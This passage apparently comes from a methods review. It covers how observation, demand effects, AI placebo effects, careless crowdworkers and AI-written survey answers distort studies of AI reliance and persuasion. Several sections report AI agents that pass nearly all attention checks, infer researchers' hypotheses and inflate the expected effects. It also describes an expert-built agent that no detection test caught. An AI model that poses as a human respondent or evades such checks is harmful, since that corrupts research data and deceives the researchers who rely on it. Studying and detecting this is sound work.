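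This independence lowered their final accuracy to 78.2%, compared with 80.9% in the control group. By Almog's rough calculation, participants who expected a review were rejecting advice that was right 85% of the time in favour of their own answers, which were right about 25% of the time. The two groups' first answers were about equally accurate and took about as long, so there was no sign that expecting a review made people try harder in general.

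Demand characteristics could still have contributed, since only one group knew that the researchers were interested in its use of AI. But the instructions did not suggest that either high or low use was better, and Almog treats concern about the researcher's opinion as the subject of the experiment, not a flaw in it. Both groups expected a call, so the experiment measures the effect of having one's AI use reviewed, not the full effect of being seen. In an exploratory analysis, white participants showed no response, and the reduction came from the about 80 participants from other ethnic groups, too few to establish who is most sensitive to such a review.

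### When an AI learns from people or assesses them

People may also change their behaviour because they think an AI will learn from it. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses, with neither getting anything after a refusal. Participants responded to 24 proposals for splitting $10, and some were told that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session. In the first experiment, with 213 participants, this group refused more of the offers of $1 to $3 than the control group did. In the second, participants also refused more low offers when they knew that only other people would face the AI they trained. The bonus was 5% of the amount from one round, so refusing $3 cost participants at most 15 cents.

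Participants who were training the AI saw a picture of a webcam in every round, but the control group did not. The researchers included the picture to remind participants that they were training the AI, but it may also have made them feel watched. These two experiments cannot fully separate the effect of wanting to teach the AI from the effect of feeling watched.

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments in which people again changed their behaviour to train an AI to be fair. The change persisted when participants returned for another session and were told that their responses would no longer train an AI. In a reliance study that puts the same people through both conditions, the effect of one condition could therefore carry over into the next. Participants in these experiments were playing games, not taking advice, so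 applying the result to reliance requires some guesswork. If a consent form says that conversations may help to train the model, some participants might reject a mediocre answer that they would normally accept, hoping to teach the model to do better.

*AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants, which found that people describe themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they expect to be assessed by an AI rather than a person. One of the studies included a group that expected no assessment, which shows how much of the change comes from assessment of any kind. On a seven-point scale of analytical approach, the average was 5.42 in that group, 5.60 with a human assessor and 5.85 with an AI.

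People seem to present themselves differently to an AI assessor because they commonly believe that AI values analysis over feeling. When Goergen and colleagues asked participants to write down why their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong, the participants presented themselves much as they did to a human assessor. The change in self-presentation resembles a demand effect, but participants were guessing what the assessor would reward, not what the researchers predicted. Most of the evidence concerns how people describe themselves when applying for a job or admission. It does not show whether people rely more or less on AI advice when an AI will grade the result.

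Detection software is another kind of automated scrutiny. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) had 21 people write short opinion pieces about remote work with a chatbot's help, and warned 12 of them that an AI detection tool would analyse their writing. The warned writers spent longer on each piece (a median of about 11 minutes, compared with 9) and exchanged slightly more messages with the chatbot. But most writers in both groups submitted text that closely matched one of the chatbot's replies.

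Another 251 people then compared pairs of pieces, one by a warned writer and one by an unwarned writer, and chose the one they thought a human had written. They picked the warned writer's piece in 54.13% of 1,999 comparisons. Because all the comparisons used the same 41 texts, having many judges helps show which of those texts seemed more human, but not whether a warning would affect other writers in the same way. One warned writer never used the chatbot, and without that person's work the figure drops to about 52%, which could easily be chance. Tabach also alternated between the two conditions as people signed up instead of assigning them at random. The experiment suggests that a warning may lead some people to edit more and others to abandon the chatbot, but it is too small to show how often either happens.

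### The AI placebo effect

An AI placebo effect is a change in behaviour or judgement caused by believing that an AI is at work, whatever the system does. The name comes from medicine, where patients may feel better after taking a pill with no active ingredient. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), Kosch, Welsch and colleagues tested the idea with word puzzles in which participants unscrambled letters. The researchers told some participants that a system would adapt the puzzles to them, but the system did not adapt them.

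The first experiment had 255 participants after exclusions. The control group heard that the puzzles would not adapt to them, and a second group heard that the puzzles would become easier or harder depending on their errors. A third group heard that an AI would use the webcam to judge their stress from their heart rate and facial expressions. Participants who believed in the error-based system expected to do better than the control group did, and rated their performance higher afterwards. The description of the webcam system had no clear effect on expected or self-rated performance. Each group solved between 68% and 71% of the puzzles.

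In the second experiment, 75 people worked on puzzles with and without the supposed webcam AI. They expected to solve 24.4 of 40 puzzles with the AI and 21.1 without it, but actually solved 61.2% and 60.8%. Afterwards, they still believed they had done better with the AI. Researchers relying on such ratings would have concluded that a non-existent system improved performance.

It is less clear whether expectations can improve actual performance. People who expected more from the AI did relatively better with it (a correlation of 0.28), but this may be because they already had some idea of how well they would do. The webcam story also came with a live camera picture, so any effect of believing in the AI can't be separated from the effect of being on camera.

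Later experiments changed what people believed about the AI. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2024) told participants in a letter-recognition task that an AI would either improve or worsen their performance, although again there was no AI. Participants had high expectations whichever they were told, and tended to do slightly better when they thought an AI was present. Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023) had participants talk to the same chatbot after telling them that it had caring motives, manipulative motives or none. Those who came to see its motives as caring rated it as more trustworthy, empathetic and effective.

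These effects may differ in size with current systems. Kosch and colleagues ran their experiments before the release of ChatGPT, when few participants could have compared a description of an AI with their own experience of a capable one. People who use chatbots every day may pay less attention to a researcher's description, but they may also be more willing to believe an extravagant one because AI can now do so much.

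Believing that an AI is involved can also make people less cooperative. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025), people playing five economic games made choices that lowered payoffs when their partner was an AI instead of a human. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* compared 600 participants in Japan with 604 in the United States. The Americans cooperated less with AI agents than with humans, while the Japanese participants cooperated equally with both.

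Nearly everyone in a typical persuasion study knows that they are talking to an AI, so the difference between them and people who had no conversation includes any effect of knowing this. An active control removes part of that effect.

### A hard case: checking an answer in a recorded session

A participant in a recorded session might ask a chatbot how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge, then check the answer with a search engine. The researchers would count this as a sign of low reliance, but they could not tell from the recording why she checked. Testing each possible reason would require a different comparison group.

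| Possible reason for checking | Comparison group | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| She always checks advice about food | People doing the same task with as little observation as possible | They check just as often |
| Someone will watch the recording | People who know that software logs their clicks but that nobody will watch them | They check less |
| She has guessed that the study is about trust in AI | People who hear a different purpose, with the same recording | They check less |
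| She expects an AI to make mistakes | People who see the same answer labelled as a human expert's | They check less |
| She wants to help train the model | People who hear that nothing they do will train it | They check less |

The first two explanations are the hardest to separate, because participants who consent to a study know that researchers will collect data about them. Comparing a watched group with a group whose clicks are only logged therefore measures only the effect of the additional observation. Some of the checking in the logged group may also be a response to being in a study.

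Researchers can separate the effect of being observed from the effect of demand by varying observation and the stated purpose of the study independently. In an invented example, participants who think the study is about the accuracy of AI check 42% of answers when a researcher will watch the recording and 30% when software only logs their clicks. Among those who think it is about page layout, the figures are 40% and 29%. Being watched adds 11 or 12 percentage points whatever the stated purpose, while the purpose adds only 1 or 2, so observation explains much more of the checking than demand does. If the watched participants in the layout group had checked only 30% of answers, observation would matter mainly to people who thought they knew what the researchers were judging.

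Research on cameras gives only a rough idea of how large the effect of recording might be. *Evaluating the impact of video cameras on participant behaviour in research* (Herath, Kulas and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 studies published up to 2022. In the nine studies with suitable data, an average of 15% of participants said the camera had changed their behaviour (95% confidence interval 8% to 23%). People may not notice the change or may not want to admit it, and the few studies with objective measures had conflicting results. Six studies suggested that people become more comfortable or react less the longer they are on camera, so a ten-minute session may be affected more than a week of recorded work.

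### Which way the effects push measured reliance

Only Almog's experiment measured how often people followed an AI's advice under different conditions of observation. The other directions in this table are inferences from related behaviour.

| Influence on participants | Probable effect on measured reliance | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A person will review their use of AI | Lower | Almog measured this directly |
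| The session is recorded | Probably lower, if people check more | Studies of cameras and observation outside AI |
| Their choices will train the AI | Possibly lower | Treiman and colleagues found more refusals of unfair offers |
| An AI will assess them | Unknown | Goergen and colleagues studied self-presentation |
| Detection software will scan their work | Unknown | Tabach found mixed reactions among a few writers |
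| They have high expectations of the AI | Probably higher | Kosch and colleagues measured ratings and puzzle scores, not reliance |
| They dislike dealing with an AI | Probably lower, depending on the population | Economic games with AI partners |

People who become reluctant to follow an AI may reject correct advice as well as wrong advice, as the fall in accuracy in Almog's experiment suggests. If they accept fewer wrong answers only because they accept fewer answers overall, a study will report less overreliance than it would find among the same people at home, but it will not show that they are better at spotting mistakes.

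That lower figure would be misleading for someone privately asking a chatbot about a rash, but it could be fairly accurate for an employee whose manager reviews records of AI use.

Several of these influences can act in the same study. If a researcher describes a tool as highly advanced and then records people using it, the description may raise reliance while the recording lowers it. These two errors could cancel out and produce a result close to everyday behaviour, but the result could change if the researcher kept recording and described the tool more modestly.

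## Paid online participants and AI-written answers

Critics of studies that rely on crowdworkers often treat four separate problems as one. The people who sign up may differ from everyone else, may have taken hundreds of earlier studies, may answer carelessly or dishonestly, and may let an AI write their answers. These problems can bias a result in different directions, and fixing one can make another worse.

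### Who volunteers

Self-selection occurs when people decide whether to take part, and those who do differ from those who don't. On a crowdwork platform, people choose whether to join, which studies to take and whether to finish them. A study advertised as a chat with an AI about politics tends to attract people who like chatbots or politics. Researchers can set quotas, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did for sex, age and political party, but these quotas do not balance participants' interest in AI.

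Random assignment still gives a fair comparison among the people who volunteered, so self-selection mainly threatens external validity. Suppose a chatbot moves frequent chatbot users by 12 points and everyone else by 4. If frequent users make up 70% of a study's participants but 40% of the public, the average effect is 9.6 points among participants and 7.2 points among the public. The study's estimate would be accurate for its participants but a third too high for the public.

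The choice of platform also changes who takes part. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, recruited adults in the United States from both Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk. On each platform, they required an approval rate above 98%, meaning that earlier clients had accepted nearly all of a person's work. The Mechanical Turk participants were younger and more willing to give advice about technology. Neither group is a random sample of the public, and a study of trust in AI might get different answers from each.

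### Experience from earlier studies

Some participants take studies almost as a job. In a survey of about 800 Prolific users by Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero, 40% had taken seven or more surveys in the previous 24 hours (described in Zulkey, 2024, *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate*). Someone with that much practice may already know the answer to a trick question. They may also have seen the other version of the same experiment, which makes it much easier to work out what the researchers are comparing.

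In a 2015 study, Chandler and colleagues had people complete the same experimental tasks twice, days or weeks apart. The effects were markedly smaller the second time, especially among people who switched to the other version of a task. Because participants repeated the same tasks within a short time, the reduction is probably larger than it would be for people who had only taken part in similar studies.

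Participants who have already argued with several persuasive chatbots may recognise the next one sooner, particularly if earlier debriefings explained the techniques. Studies that recruit them would then underestimate how persuasive AI is to people encountering such a chatbot for the first time. However, the public is also gaining experience with chatbots, so an inexperienced sample would not necessarily be more realistic.

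Researchers often recruit experienced participants to avoid careless ones. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025), a study of persuasion, admitted only people with between 1,000 and 10,000 earlier submissions and an average approval rate of at least 95%. This rule excludes newcomers who might click through at random, but it also means that nobody in the study is new to research. One alternative is to use panels recruited by random sampling, whose members tend to take fewer surveys than members of panels that anyone can join, according to *Public opinion trends in American society*.

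### Careless and dishonest answers

Careless participants answer without reading properly, and dishonest ones give false answers on purpose, for example to qualify for a study. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, an article from the Association for Psychological Science, quotes psychologist Justin Sulik's estimate that 5% to 10% of online data is likely to be junk, depending on the platform. It also describes a 2022 paper that attributed more than 97% of the responses in a Mechanical Turk sample to bots (programs that fill in surveys automatically). Sulik objected that the paper counted unfinished questionnaires and treated every failed attention check as the work of a bot, although attentive people fail such checks too.

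Leib Litman, a psychologist who co-founded the recruitment company CloudResearch, investigated who was producing bad data on Mechanical Turk. Litman's team showed participants pictures of objects that have different names in American and Indian English, such as an eggplant, called a brinjal in India. Among participants with a history of giving poor data, 96% used the Indian names. Video interviews confirmed that suspected bots were people, many living abroad and speaking little English. Litman has a commercial interest in the subject because CloudResearch sells access to screened participants, but the interviews are strong evidence that real people can produce answers that look automated.

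These participants also said yes more often than no, possibly because a yes can qualify them for further studies. This habit can badly distort estimates of rare behaviour. If nobody in a survey has drunk bleach but 5% of participants answer yes to every question, the estimate will be 5%. A 2020 survey by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention suggested that some Americans were drinking bleach to prevent COVID-19, but attempts to replicate it found serious problems with the data.

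Random answers and automatic agreement affect an experiment differently. In the invented examples below, participants say whether they support a policy, and some have talked to a chatbot that argues for it. The chatbot really raises support from 40% to 60% in the first three rows and has no effect in the last two.

| Careless participants | Support in control group | Support in treatment group | Measured effect |
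|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| 20% of each group answer at random | 42% | 58% | 16 points |
| 20% of each group always agree | 52% | 68% | 16 points |
| None | 40% | 40% | 0 points |
| 5% of the control group and 20% of the treatment group always agree | 43% | 52% | 9 points |

Random answers pull both groups towards 50%, which shrinks the difference between them. Automatic agreement also shrinks a real effect if both groups do it equally often. But if one group does it more, for instance because a ten-minute chat left the treatment group bored and impatient, it creates a false effect. If those participants had answered randomly instead of agreeing, the difference in the last row would be only 1.5 points.

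Automatic agreement can also make unrelated answers look connected. Suppose 10% of 900 careful participants say they have taken medicine on a chatbot's advice, and 10% say a chatbot has changed their vote. If the two answers are unrelated, about nine people would say yes to both. If 100 participants who agree with everything are added, 57% of those who report taking the medicine also report changing their vote, compared with 10% of the others. A researcher might wrongly conclude that people who trust chatbots about health also trust them about politics.

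In a study of reliance, every click on "accept" counts as agreement. If a fifth of participants accept everything and the other four-fifths, who are careful, accept 20% of the AI's wrong answers, the measured rate of overreliance is 36%. That figure is an artifact if people accept everything only to finish the study, but the same behaviour at work would be real overreliance.

Comparisons of platforms find large differences in data quality. *Data quality in online human-subjects research* (2023) compared five sources of participants. People from Prolific and CloudResearch were more likely to pass attention checks, follow instructions and give meaningful answers than people from Mechanical Turk, the survey company Qualtrics or a pool of undergraduates. A larger audit, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), collected answers from 5,200 respondents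 on ten platforms. Companies that manage their own participants provided better data than marketplaces that pass on participants from other suppliers, and cost less per usable answer despite their higher prices. Prolific, which manages its own participants, funded the audit, but the ranking agrees with the earlier comparison.

### How many participants use AI?

Estimates of how many paid participants use AI run from about 1% to over 80%. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what researchers counted and where they looked.

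The highest estimate for Prolific comes from a laboratory at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin. In *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025), Rilla, Werner and colleagues wrote that up to 45% of submissions showed evident signs of AI. But according to a box in the same paper, 45% of participants in a pilot study had copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question. The published version, *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026), uses this more cautious description. Many of the answers looked AI-written, and one included the phrase "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do". However, a participant might also copy a word to look it up, so 45% is closer to an upper limit than an estimate of AI use.

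In a survey by Simone Zhang, Xu and Alvero, about a third of the Prolific users admitted having used AI to help with open-ended survey questions, but less than 10% did so very frequently. That third would include someone who had used a chatbot in only one survey out of a hundred, so the figure is a poor guide to the share of AI-written answers in a particular study. The most common reason people gave for using AI was that they needed help expressing their thoughts, and many turned to it when instructions were unclear.

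In *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) asked 161 Prolific workers to summarise scientific abstracts. A program trained on AI summaries and on human summaries written before chatbots became widespread classified between 33% and 35% of the workers' summaries as AI-written. Summarising is tedious for people and easy for a language model, so this task probably attracts more AI use than a rating slider or a question about someone's own life.

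Xu and Malkin ran an ordinary survey of about five minutes on drones and privacy. They flagged participants who copied a question and pasted in outside text, pasted an answer to every open-ended question, or admitted using AI. In July and August 2025, they flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. These figures are imprecise because only about 50 people took part from each platform. The 8% represents four people, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 2% and 19%. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some of them may have been working together.

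The consent form also told participants that the researchers would record their typing and clicks. This may have discouraged some of them from using AI, so the rate in an ordinary survey may be higher. However, Veselovsky and colleagues found that knowing about studies that track AI use did not significantly affect whether workers used AI.

| Study | Participants | What the researchers counted | Share |
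|---|---|---|---|
| Rilla and colleagues | Prolific, one pilot study | Copying or pasting on one page | 45% |
| Simone Zhang, Xu and Alvero | Prolific, about 800 people | Admitting any past use of AI in surveys | About a third |
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Prolific, 161 people | Summaries that a program classified as AI-written | 33–35% |
| Xu and Malkin | Prolific, 50 people | Suspicious pasting or admitting AI use in this survey | 8% |
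| Xu and Malkin | Mechanical Turk, 49 people | Suspicious pasting or admitting AI use in this survey | 83.7% |

Neither participants' own reports nor researchers' impressions reliably show who used AI. Participants often deny it. Veselovsky and colleagues found strong signs of AI use, such as leftover text from the ChatGPT website, in the answers of 31 workers, and only 11 of them admitted it. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*. Of the 100 who had experience with crowdworkers' written answers, 44 had noticed AI-written ones, and many of these took unusually fast completion as a sign. But in Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected AI users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for the others, although the difference was not statistically significant.

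How much AI use harms a study depends on what participants use it for. A participant who asks a chatbot to correct their grammar still gives their own opinion, but one who asks for a whole answer submits the chatbot's opinion instead. Xu and Malkin could not tell these two uses apart, but the suspected AI answers were longer and more similar to one another. Of the suspected AI users, 11% wanted drone operators to delete their data, compared with about 30% of the other participants.

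Participants who use AI can also be careless. Only 67% of suspected AI users passed a multiple-choice comprehension check, compared with 91% of the others, even though the chatbots that Xu and Malkin tried answered it correctly. The suspected users may have let a chatbot write their long answers and clicked through the rest. An AI-written paragraph therefore does not show that an AI chose the participant's rating, or that the participant thought about the rating.

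### Autonomous agents

An autonomous agent is an AI program that can complete an entire survey by itself. Many researchers became alarmed about such agents after *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) tested one on attention checks, which are questions meant to catch careless people and simple bots. The agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials. It also gave consistent answers for invented people of different ages, incomes and levels of education.

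The agent produced a form of demand effect. Westwood gave it an experiment that tests whether people are more willing to support a military strike on a non-democracy than on a democracy. The agent inferred this hypothesis in more than 84% of trials. Its answers showed 57% support for a strike on a non-democracy and 23% for a strike on a democracy, compared with 50% and 41% among people in Mummolo and Peterson's earlier study. The gap between the two was 24.4 percentage points larger for the agent. In an experiment on attitudes to welfare, its answers exaggerated the expected result by only about 3 points.

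Agents like this would be worse than participants who click at random, because they could enlarge an effect in the direction the researchers expect. If the effect were 24.4 points larger among agents than among humans, a sample with 1% agents would overstate the human effect by about a quarter of a point, and a sample with 40% agents would overstate it by nearly 10 points.

Westwood showed what an agent could do but did not claim that agents were common. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that an agent completing a survey a researcher gives it is very different from one that keeps an account on a managed platform, with identity checks and a long record of behaviour. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published Westwood's paper, rejected the reply. The distinction is sound, even though one of the reply's authors works for Prolific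 and another used to advise the company.

The 2026 audit tried to count the agents on real platforms. It flagged 11% to 16% of responses from Mechanical Turk and no more than about 1% elsewhere. The auditors concluded that most of the flagged responses came from older, simpler bots rather than modern AI agents. The flagged answers were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, whereas three AI chatbots given the same survey did better than people on nearly all measures.

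Retraction Watch reports in *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* that Prolific funded the audit and created the detection tool. The lead author, Andrew Gordon, and one other author work for Prolific, and a third used to advise it. The other authors are academics who said that Prolific had not paid them. Westwood declined an invitation to collaborate, and objected that Prolific had a financial stake in the result and had not made its tool available for outside testing.

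The tool made no mistakes on 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people. But all the AI surveys came from five known systems, so the test does not show how well the tool would detect an agent built to evade it.

In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. The five tests that worked best wrongly flagged 2.4% of the in-person participants. The same five tests flagged 6% of participants on Prolific, between 9% and 20% on five other platforms, and 41% on Mechanical Turk.

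Some of the flagged participants must have been people. If the tests catch every agent and wrongly flag 2.4% of people, a sample with 6% flagged contains about 3.7% agents, and one with 41% flagged contains about 40%. The difference between Prolific and the people tested in person was not statistically significant, so the data are also compatible with no agents on Prolific. The in-person group had research assistants nearby, but people at home may fail a test because they paste text or look up answers, so even the corrected figures may be too high.

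Pasting could also help explain why Zhang and colleagues flagged many more participants on Mechanical Turk than the audit did. Their typing and pasting test flagged 37% there by itself, and Xu and Malkin's results suggest that many people on the platform pasted in AI-written answers. The audit also used participants with high approval ratings. These differences make it hard to tell which figure is more accurate, but both studies suggest that agents were uncommon on Prolific, where many AI persuasion studies recruit.

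Both studies could have missed some agents. In a challenge set by Zhang and colleagues, an expert who knew all their tests built an agent that they never caught. The agent cost $6.23 per survey, each of which paid $1, and took almost three times as long as a person. Westwood had estimated a cost of about five cents for a survey paying $1.50. Agents like the expert's could become profitable as AI gets cheaper.

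Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, read Zhang and colleagues' results with more alarm, writing that agents are already corrupting the information societies use to observe themselves. One finding seems to support them. Participants who failed the tests rated using AI to complete surveys as more ethical than others did, and removing them brought the Mechanical Turk average close to the in-person group's. But people who use AI to answer surveys may sincerely think it acceptable, so some of the removed ratings could have been honest human opinions.

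Amazon Mechanical Turk, the platform with the worst figures in these comparisons, closed permanently on 30 September 2026. Its problems still matter for anyone reading studies that used it after chatbots became common.

### When a chatbot talks to a chatbot

An AI-written answer in an ordinary survey replaces one person's opinion, but in a study of AI persuasion, a participant may use a chatbot to write their side of the conversation with the chatbot being tested. The participant may copy messages between the two without reading them and then choose a rating at random. If an AI agent completes the whole study, it also supplies the ratings before and after the conversation, so the recorded change doesn't reflect any person's attitude.

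Studies of personalised persuasion are especially vulnerable to AI-written answers. *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* (2025) describes a chatbot that asks participants about their age, hobbies and location, then asks what keeps them from living more sustainably and adapts its arguments to the answers. If a participant used another chatbot to reply, it could invent all these details, and the study would then measure how well the first chatbot tailored its arguments to a made-up person.

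AI use may also differ between groups. If only the treatment group has to write messages, only that group has a reason to paste a chatbot's text. Excluding everyone with suspicious messages would then remove people from the treatment group but leave similar people in the control group, which undoes some of the balance that random assignment created. An active control, in which the control group also chats with an AI, reduces this problem.

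Undisclosed chatbot use can also distort other kinds of AI study. In a trial of an AI assistant's benefits, people in the "no AI" group may secretly use a chatbot. If the assistant raises scores by 10 points and 30% of the control group get the same help elsewhere, the measured gain will be only 7 points. In a study of reliance, a participant may ask a second chatbot to check the first one's answer. The researchers would record low reliance on the AI they are testing, although the participant relied on AI throughout.

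The studies that estimated AI use covered surveys and a summarising task, not persuasion conversations, so there is little direct evidence on how often participants use a chatbot to reply to the chatbot being tested.

The share of participants who use AI limits how much of a typical result their answers could explain. In the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, who recruited through Prolific, support rose by 12.6 points without any disclosure. Suppose that 8% of those participants, the share that Xu and Malkin flagged on Prolific, had a chatbot write their side of the conversation. If each of them had moved by the full 100 points, they would have added 8 points to the average shift, so AI use at that rate could not explain the whole effect. A more plausible movement of 40 points each would have added about 3 points. The same calculation would not rule out AI use as the full explanation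 in a sample with as much of it as Xu and Malkin found on Mechanical Turk.

### What reduces AI use

Veselovsky and colleagues tested countermeasures on 720 Prolific workers, who were again asked to summarise an abstract. They directly asked some workers not to use AI, hinted that others should use their own words, and did neither for the rest. They also showed the abstract as an image to some workers and disabled copying and pasting for others. Combining the direct request with the image reduced estimated AI use from 27.6% to 15.9%. The hint alone had no significant effect.

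Workers who received the direct request wrote summaries that kept fewer of the abstract's important terms. This was also true among the summaries classified as human. These workers may have avoided copying useful phrases for fear of looking as if they had used AI. For a study of how people write, a person's summary may be more useful than a chatbot's even if it is worse.

Xu and Malkin asked one group on Prolific to promise not to use AI, after explaining that the research needed the opinions of real people. The share of suspected users fell from 8% (four people) to zero, which could be chance. Such requests may also deter some agents. In February 2026, the researchers instructed three commercial browser agents to complete their surveys. When the survey asked for answers without AI, the Claude and Gemini agents each completed none of 30 attempts, while the Perplexity agent completed seven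 of 30. The Gemini agent had not completed the ordinary survey either, so the request visibly affected only the other two.

Disabling copying and pasting had mixed results on Mechanical Turk. Xu and Malkin estimated that at least 27.5% of participants still used AI, far fewer than the 83.7% they had flagged when pasting was possible. But about 29% now gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that asked for an explanation, or "traffic jam" to one about handling data. Blocking pasting also removed the researchers' best evidence of AI use, so the two estimates of AI use come from different methods. Blocking pasting might work better on a platform with more conscientious participants.

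After their pilot study, Rilla and colleagues combined several measures, including bot checks and a block on pasting. In the main study, 4.7% of participants tried to copy or paste, compared with 45% in the pilot. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the pilot or the main study, so other differences between the two may have contributed to the drop. Several participants who passed every check still gave identical nonsensical answers.

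## Assigned conversations and the size of persuasion effects

A participant who reads carefully and writes every message personally may still be having a conversation that would never have happened outside the study. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) note in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* that most research on AI persuasion uses assigned exposure, a design in which participants must read the message or use the system being tested, whether or not they would have chosen to. For example, a participant is told that the topic is rent control and has to exchange a few messages about it to get paid.

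### Receiving and accepting a message

Outside a study, persuasion takes two steps. A person must receive a message and then accept it. The political scientist John Zaller drew this distinction in a 1992 book on public opinion, and Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, applied it to chatbots. Assigned exposure guarantees the first step, so the experiment measures only the second. A simple product connects the two:

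**average effect on everyone = share of people reached × average effect on those reached**

If a conversation moves people by 10 points but only 5% of voters have it, average opinion among voters moves by half a point. This assumes that people who talk to chatbots in ordinary life respond like the study's participants, which is doubtful. Someone who chooses to argue about politics with a chatbot may hold firmer opinions than a paid participant, or may be unusually curious about the other side.

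Researchers who run these experiments know about the problem. In AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), David Rand, one of Hackenburg's co-authors, points out that chatbots can persuade only people who engage with them, which he calls a high bar.

### The same gap in older research

In a 1959 article, the psychologist Carl Hovland tried to explain why experiments tended to find large changes of attitude while surveys of the public tended to find small ones. One of his explanations was that everyone in an experiment receives the message, whereas people elsewhere choose what they read and hear.

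Barabas and Jerit (2010), in *Are Survey Experiments Externally Valid?*, compared the effects of real news in survey experiments and in everyday life. In April 2007, the trustees of Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, warned that its trust fund would run out before the fund for public pensions. A month earlier, the researchers had given the same basic facts to randomly chosen participants in two surveys. They then checked whether the announcement changed what other people knew and believed. In 2008 they did the same with news of a redesigned citizenship test.

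Reading the facts in a survey raised the share of correct answers by an average of 17 percentage points. The announcements had no detectable effect on the public as a whole, and only about 30% of participants used a news source that had carried the facts. Among people likely to have seen the news, knowledge rose by an average of 11 points relative to everyone else. Beliefs, such as whether Medicare was in crisis, moved by 7 points in the surveys and by about 1 point among people likely to have seen the news.

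For knowledge, a rough calculation splits the gap into two parts. If 30% of people see the news and their knowledge rises by 11 points, the average gain across everyone is 3.3 points, about a fifth of the effect in the surveys. Lack of exposure divides the effect by 3.3, and weaker learning among those exposed divides it by another 1.5. Barabas and Jerit suspect that competing news weakened the message even for people who saw it. Their samples were small, so each comparison had at best about an even chance of detecting a change in beliefs as large as the one in the survey experiment.

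Timing can also widen the gap. In *Comparing Contemporaneous Laboratory and Field Experiments on Media Effects*, Jerit, Barabas and Clifford (2013) randomly divided 12,000 voters around Tallahassee, Florida, between a laboratory experiment and a field experiment. In the laboratory, half of the 417 people who came read four negative newspaper stories about the state's governor, and everyone answered questions in the same session. In the field experiment, half of the households received the stories in a free Sunday newspaper, and 1,135 people later returned a questionnaire by post. The stories lowered approval of the governor by 9 points in the laboratory but made no detectable difference among people who received them at home.

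Four of the 17 outcomes differed significantly between the two settings. Three of these differences disappeared when Jerit and colleagues included only people who returned the questionnaire within a week. People who reply quickly may differ from those who reply later, but the pattern suggests that some laboratory effects look large partly because researchers measure them so soon.

### What it costs to start a conversation

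Chen and colleagues applied this reasoning to AI by estimating what both steps cost. They first ran two survey experiments on Prolific with more than 10,000 participants. When people had to take part, a conversation with a Claude model was about as persuasive as a video of a human advocate or a real campaign advertisement. In the first experiment, both the chatbot and the video raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents. Support rose by about 13 percentage points at first and was still about 5 points higher a month later.

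The researchers then bought advertisements on Meta inviting people to talk to a chatbot outside a survey, first without pay and then for a dollar. To estimate the cost of persuading one voter, they divided the cost of a conversation by the lasting effect of 5 percentage points, or 0.05.

| Method | Cost of one conversation or view | Estimated cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, unpaid invitation on Meta | $3.68 | $74 |
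| Chatbot, invitation on Meta with $1 payment | $2.64 | $53 |
| Chatbot, participants from Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |
| Campaign advertisement on YouTube | $0.05 | $100 |

The chatbot looks cheaper because the calculation assumes that 1% of the advertisement's effect in a survey experiment would survive in the real world, compared with 100% of the chatbot's. Chen and colleagues had asked 12 academics and campaign professionals to estimate the advertisement's percentage, and 1% was the lowest answer. With the median answer of 14%, the advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, much less than the chatbot. The researchers acknowledge that the chatbot's figure may be too favourable, since people recruited through Prolific engaged more with it than people recruited through Meta.

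Their evidence on reach involves less guesswork. The paid invitation, which offered a dollar, appeared to 8,253 people on Meta. Only 73 of them, less than 1%, sent the chatbot at least two messages.

Models have since become better at the second step. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested four models available in August 2025 on the same immigration policy. Conversations raised support by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 points for a video of up to a minute featuring a human advocate. But participants again could not choose whether to have the conversation, so the experiment does not show whether better models would reach more voters.

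### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

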